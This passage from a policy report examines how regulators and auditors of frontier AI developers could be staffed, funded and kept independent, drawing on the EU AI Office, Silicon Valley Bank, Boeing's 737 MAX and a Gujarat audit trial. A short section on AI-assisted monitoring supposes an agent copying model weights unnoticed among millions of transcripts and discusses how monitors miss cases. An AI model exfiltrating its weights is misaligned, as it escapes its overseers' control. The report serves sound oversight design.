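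Central supervision makes better use of scarce experts. If each of the 27 member states hired five AI specialists, that would take 135 people, almost as many as the open letter proposes for supervising every general-purpose model in the EU. A team of five also can't cover biology, cybersecurity and law. Small countries would do better to borrow specialists from the AI Office, if it has any to spare.

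### What a headcount leaves out

Audit posts are useful only once capable people fill them, and the AI Office had difficulty hiring from the start. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* noted that the office still had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. The UK institute had taken less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers. At least two AI Office staff moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer.

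Staff turnover can leave a regulator with far fewer experienced people than it has posts. Suppose a regulator has 160 posts, people stay for three years, and each vacancy takes nine months to fill because recruitment and security vetting are slow. Each post is then occupied 80% of the time, so about 128 people are at work on an average day. If new recruits need six months to learn a developer's systems, only about 107 of the 128 are fully useful. If people stayed six years and the regulator filled vacancies in three months, the same 160 posts would provide about 141 experienced people, or 34 more.

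Pay is an obvious reason for staff to leave. The main US civil service pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times that, plus shares. Some people will accept less for work they consider important, particularly early in their careers or after making money elsewhere, but a regulator that depends on them will find it harder to keep staff with families and mortgages. US bank regulators partly solved this by getting permission to set their own, higher pay scales.

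Higher pay would help one regulator recruit, but it would help regulators as a group less. According to Lawfare, the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Embedded assessments draw on the same pool, as do the UK institute and the developers' safety teams. If the AI Office hired six people from Apollo Research, it would gain a team, but OpenAI might lose one of its few outside evaluators. Only training increases the total number of evaluators. A regulator could hire good software engineers and security specialists and teach them to evaluate models, which is slower but doesn't take evaluators from anyone else.

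Staff numbers also leave out the cost of computing power. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation, but a regulator that wanted to use another company's model would have to pay for the computing power.

### What it would cost and who could pay

Suppose each of 160 staff costs $400,000 a year, including pay, offices and secure equipment, for a total of $64 million. Suppose also that officials carry out ten analyses the size of the Hugging Face investigation at each of five developers every year. At $400,000 of computing per analysis, these 50 analyses add $20 million, bringing the annual budget to $84 million, or about $17 million per developer.

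A developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay less than 0.1% of that revenue. A company that had just reached $1 billion a year in AI research spending would pay 1.7% of that spending, which is noticeable but manageable. Paying each of 60 specialists an extra $400,000 to compete with industry salaries would add $24 million, or under $5 million per developer. The money is therefore fairly easy to find if developers provide it, but civil service pay rules are a harder obstacle.

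This budget leaves out the developers' own staff time and the cost of any delayed releases.

Fees on regulated companies are standard in finance, and they free a supervisor from yearly arguments over public spending. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large platforms a supervisory fee of at most 0.05% of their worldwide net income. But a fee capped this way would raise nothing from a frontier developer that has enormous revenue and no profit. A fee based on revenue or AI spending would avoid this problem.

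In return for the fees companies pay, the FDA's draft agreement with the device industry sets targets for speed. The average time to a decision on products similar to ones already on sale would fall from 128 days in the 2028 fiscal year to 112 in 2032. The agency would also aim to answer 90% of companies' early requests for advice within 70 days, for up to 5,000 requests a year. These targets are useful to companies waiting to sell a product, but they also give managers a reason to move staff from monitoring old products to reviewing new ones whenever reviews fall behind. A supervisor of AI developers funded this way could make quick release decisions but neglect the agents inside the company. Legislators could prevent that by setting the fee in law, without negotiated targets, or by adding targets for work after release, such as how soon officials check a repair.

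### Getting more from the staff there are

The European Commission has appointed 60 independent scientists to its Scientific Panel for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel gives the AI Office expertise it couldn't hire, but not much labour. If each member worked 20 days a year, the panel would do about as much work as five or six full-time officials. Contractors can provide more. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help with monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models. At €200,000 per person per year, that would buy about 45 person-years of work. Officials still need to know enough to specify the work and recognise a poor result.

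Secondments could bring in people with more recent knowledge, for instance from the UK institute to the AI Office or from a university to either. They suit a project of a few months better than the long relationship with a company that a dedicated team needs, because secondees leave just as they learn how the company works.

A regulator needs fewer staff if it assigns full teams only to the companies that pose the most risk. Suppose it assigns 15 people to each of five frontier developers and two to each of the next 20 companies, with a shared pool of 40. It needs 155 people, whereas full teams for all 25 companies, with the same pool, would take 415. The weakness is that a company in the second tier might make a sudden advance, and its two officials would have to notice. They could at least ask for quarterly figures on computing power and test results, and move a company to the first tier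 when its figures jumped.

**Sharing work between countries.** If the EU, the UK and the US each kept a pool of 40 specialists, 120 people would spend part of their time running similar tests on the same models. The three governments could instead divide the subjects, with one leading on biological risks and another on cyberattacks. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations but acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation. The UK institute's access depends on agreements with developers, who might not let it pass on what it learns, and EU officials must keep confidential what they obtain under the AI Act. Tests of public models are the easiest to share. Each regulator would still need its own dedicated teams, since the AI Office can't tell from a British finding about a model whether the company complied with European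 law.

AI can read far more than any team of officials, and auditors already depend on it. For example, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that its search for incidents had flagged.

People can check a sample of the transcripts the AI dismissed, but with this many transcripts, a sample can leave many mistakes undetected. Suppose an official reads 1,000 of them chosen at random, which takes about a month, and finds no mistakes. She can be 95% confident that the AI wrongly dismissed fewer than about 0.3% of the total, but out of 9 million transcripts that could still be up to about 27,000 mistakes. This is precise enough for estimating how often agents break minor rules, but the sample would probably miss a single transcript in which an agent copied the model weights.

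False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a monitoring tool checks a million records, of which 100 are serious, and catches 90 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, officials have to read about 10,000 false alarms to find those 90, which at ten minutes each is a year's work for one person. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% cuts the work to just over a month. Either way, the tool misses ten serious cases, and reading the flagged records won't reveal them.

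Automation replaces people who would have read logs line by line, but because of these limits a regulator needs more people who can plant test cases, compare two tools on the same records, and tell when a fluent summary has left something out. The Hugging Face investigators needed those skills to catch errors in what their own AI agents wrote. A regulator that cut its technical staff to pay for better software would have nobody to find such errors.

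## Whether auditors stay independent of the companies they watch

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, is a particular threat to continuous audits because they depend on long contact and on the auditor's judgement. An official who spends years examining one developer learns how its monitoring works and whom to ask about it, but she may also come to see problems as its managers do, or hope to work there.

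### Money, familiarity and discretion

Some capture comes from money. A supervisor may go easy on a company that could later hire her at several times her salary, and a private auditor may soften a report to keep a client. This can happen without a bribe, and without either of them noticing that money has influenced them.

Officials who talk to a company's staff every week may adopt the staff's outlook, especially if they admire the people they work with. For example, an official who has often heard engineers dismiss a certain kind of alert as noise may stop asking about it. This is called cultural capture, and it can happen without any financial incentive. The risk may be higher in AI than in banking, because regulators and AI companies draw their experts from the same small group.

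Discretion makes both kinds of capture more damaging. If a rule requires a particular test before each release, a lenient inspector has to overlook a missing test, and anyone who reads the file can see that she did. If her job is to judge whether the testing was good enough, she can favour the company without breaking a rule, and confidentiality hides her decision from outsiders. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* favours supervision but acknowledges that supervisors sometimes hold real power with limited accountability.

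### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It relied on large uninsured deposits, many from technology companies, and held securities that lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, then reviewed its own work. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who hadn't directly supervised the bank wrote the review in less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight.

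They found that supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 formal findings since 2019. When the bank failed, 31 findings were still open, 15 of them more than a year old.

| What supervisors saw | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Poor management of interest rate risk | Examinations for 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Issued no formal finding until November 2022, and hadn't finished a planned downgrade when the bank failed |
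| Weak planning for large withdrawals | November 2021 | Issued six findings, all still open at the failure, and kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
| Weak governance and risk management | Autumn 2021 | Waited until August 2022 to downgrade the bank, and were still drafting an enforcement agreement when it failed |
| Problems with information technology | 2021 | Told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement, then dropped it |
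| Net withdrawals of $49 billion in 2022 | December 2022 | Sent senior officials a memo, 14 weeks before the failure |

Supervisors also underestimated the risks of the bank's concentrated deposits and investment strategy. Until 2021, they rated its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, as strong.

The table shows a different problem, slow action on known faults. In autumn 2021, the supervisory team considered downgrading the bank's governance rating but waited because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. They dropped the technology agreement because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach "too deliberative".

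None of this shows that supervisors protected the bank for money or out of loyalty. Much of the pressure came from their own leadership, so banning them from taking jobs at banks wouldn't have removed it. The American Action Forum, a think tank, found the Federal Reserve's review candid about supervisors' failures, but objected that the Federal Reserve blamed the wider causes on a 2018 loosening of bank rules instead of inflation and higher interest rates.

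A public supervisor of AI developers could have the same trouble even with excellent access. One remedy would be a time limit, such as a year, after which any open finding would go to a senior official, who would have to order a repair or explain in writing why the company needed more time. At Silicon Valley Bank, this would have forced a decision on the 15 oldest findings, but not on interest rate risk, which examiners noted as a weakness for years without issuing a finding. The time limit should therefore run from when an examiner first records a concern.

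### How Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's own employees had done most of the checking.

The FAA lets manufacturers appoint staff to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 of these representatives, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. They knew the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and they spared the FAA from hiring hundreds of engineers. The agency had delegated work for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010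 and 2018. That record may not be due to delegation, but it makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails.

The FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office with 45 staff, including 24 engineers, oversaw Boeing's 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer.

Some representatives did notice problems with MCAS. After a Boeing test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft in 2016, one questioned the system's ability to activate repeatedly. Boeing concluded that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and the concern never reached the FAA. Several also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had judged the result "catastrophic". They didn't tell the FAA either, because no rule specifically required it.

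The way Boeing's representatives communicated with the FAA made them less likely to speak up. Under an older system, each one dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The newer system put company managers in between, partly to spare FAA experts from too many questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

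The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses the FAA itself of regulatory capture and describes senior managers who sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. But capture doesn't explain every failure. FAA test pilots knew Boeing had redesigned MCAS but didn't tell the other FAA offices that needed to know.

A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary viewed delegation much more favorably. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* quotes its warning that radical changes could undermine the "collaboration and expertise" behind aviation's safety record. The two views are partly compatible, since the representatives had real expertise but what they knew often didn't reach the FAA.

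An AI regulator with few staff might want to delegate checks to a developer's safety team. If it did, the team's members would need a private way to contact officials, protection from dismissal, and a duty to report serious concerns even when the company had broken no rule. Outside auditors also need a private way to contact officials. The regulator would still have to do some checks itself. The FAA meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay involved in reviewing new ones. Much of what a frontier developer builds is new, so an AI regulator could safely delegate less than the FAA.

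### Auditors chosen and paid by their clients

A company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its third-party auditor has a lot of influence over it, even though the auditor isn't on the company's staff. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the auditor an expected $6 million (0.3 × 4 × $5 million). Concern for its reputation discourages the auditor from being too lenient, but only if somebody can tell when a report is.

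Financial auditing shows how auditors can lose their independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. However, the audited company still pays the auditor, and its own board still chooses which firm to hire.

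The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*). State rules required certain factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

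The researchers divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. In one group, factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent experts repeat 20% of the visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of readings for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, just below the legal limit. Independent experts who measured the same factories put only 19% there. Under the new system, the auditors' figure fell to 39%, compared with 14% for the experts. The gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25, though some false readings remained. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports to bring penalties.

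Under the old system, an auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. These safeguards achieved little, probably because each new auditor also needed to please its clients, and the regulator treated its reviews of audits mostly as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so their trial can't show how much each contributed. The auditors had also volunteered for the new system, which paid well. And an AI auditor's most important conclusions are often judgements, which can't be checked with an instrument the way chimney emissions can. Still, the trial is unusually direct evidence that auditors in the same profession report more honestly when clients can't choose or pay them.

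Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would assign the auditors. Because only a handful of organisations are qualified, a purely random draw might give a developer an auditor who knew little about biological weapons. The regulator could instead draw a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists. It could also fix each assignment at several years and forbid the developer to end it early, so that the auditor had time to learn the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

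### Rotation and the knowledge it costs

Regular changes of staff bring in people who haven't grown used to a company's explanations. Wills suggests moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years, but each newcomer then has to learn the company from the beginning.

Silicon Valley Bank's case suggests that a new team can catch problems its predecessors missed, but that earlier ratings can still hold it back. The bank outgrew its supervisory category in 2021, so a new team took over. Within months it had found serious weaknesses in liquidity planning, an area the earlier team had rated as strong. The new team also had more staff and applied tougher standards, so its fresh perspective doesn't fully explain the difference. But it didn't issue its first ratings until August 2022, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the old team's good rating had made downgrades harder. A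 new team should be free to reach its own rating without first having to prove its predecessors wrong.

If newcomers need six months to learn a developer's systems, they spend 10% of a five-year stay learning, and 25% of a two-year one.

If all 15 members of an audit team leave together every five years, nobody on the new team knows the company well for the first six months, during which it might release one or two major models. If three leave each year instead, auditors still spend an average of 10% of their time getting to know the company, but at least 12 experienced members remain at any time. However, those 12 may pass on the company's outlook along with their knowledge. A regulator could offset this with a separate group that examines one topic, such as the monitoring of AI agents, at every developer in turn. If one team had become too lenient, its company's results would probably differ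 noticeably from the others'.

### Limits on changing jobs

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a regulator or auditor and a company it oversees. Wills proposes several years for supervisors, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for auditors in both directions. The evidence for cooling-off periods is weaker than the evidence for changing who pays auditors. They should weaken the hope of an immediate reward, but they don't address cultural capture or an auditor's fees. They wouldn't have made Boeing's representatives more independent, because those representatives already worked for the company.

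Bans on joining a developer after leaving the regulator also make hiring harder. Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $800,000 at a developer. A two-year ban could cost her up to $1.2 million in extra pay, and people will consider that before they join the regulator. A narrower rule would bar her only from companies she had recently supervised. She could still join a competitor, and the rule would probably remove most of the temptation to favour a particular company.

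Another problem is that auditors hired from a developer may still own its shares. A regulator could make them sell the shares or bar them from auditing that company. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, but disclosure helps only if someone acts on it.

### Checking the auditors' work

A second reviewer can catch a lenient auditor, but only if the reviewer is independent too. The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington evaluated the regional office that supervised Silicon Valley Bank and rated its supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 it also praised the bank's new team. But Board staff took part in decisions about the bank's ratings, so they were partly evaluating their own work. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that regional staff may defer to Board staff for this reason.

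Adding agencies can also slow oversight. California's regulator supervised the bank jointly with the Federal Reserve, and the unfinished enforcement agreement had to go through both agencies.

The experts in Gujarat were more useful because they measured the pollution again instead of reading the auditor's report. An AI regulator could copy this by repeating some of an auditor's tests. Suppose a report covers 30 tests, the auditor misreported three, and a second team repeats six chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false result is

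1 − (24 × 23 × 22) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 50%.

If the auditor did the same in four reports, the chance of catching it at least once would rise to about 94%. Repeating the auditor's tests won't reveal that it chose easy ones, so the second team should also choose a few tests of its own.

Publishing findings lets outsiders notice leniency. Bank supervisors keep theirs secret for a good reason, since a list of a bank's weaknesses could start a run. AI developers have no depositors, and a regulator could withhold details that would help attackers but still publish how many findings each developer has open and how old they are. Legislators could use a figure such as "31 open, 15 for more than a year" to spot lax oversight, and it would be of almost no use to a thief. The evidence that publication would help is indirect. The Federal Reserve released its confidential records on Silicon Valley Bank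 only after the bank had failed, when the public could judge the supervisors but no longer press them to act.

Finally, a government can inspect the auditors themselves and remove bad ones. Gujarat and the FAA both had this power, which shows that it isn't enough. The FAA's reviews of companies with delegated authority often focused on minor matters such as paperwork errors, and it rarely removed anyone. In one case, more than three years passed between the first concerns about an engineer's work and the decision not to renew his authority. At the recent pace of releases, an AI auditor that kept its licence for that long could report on about ten more major models from a single developer.
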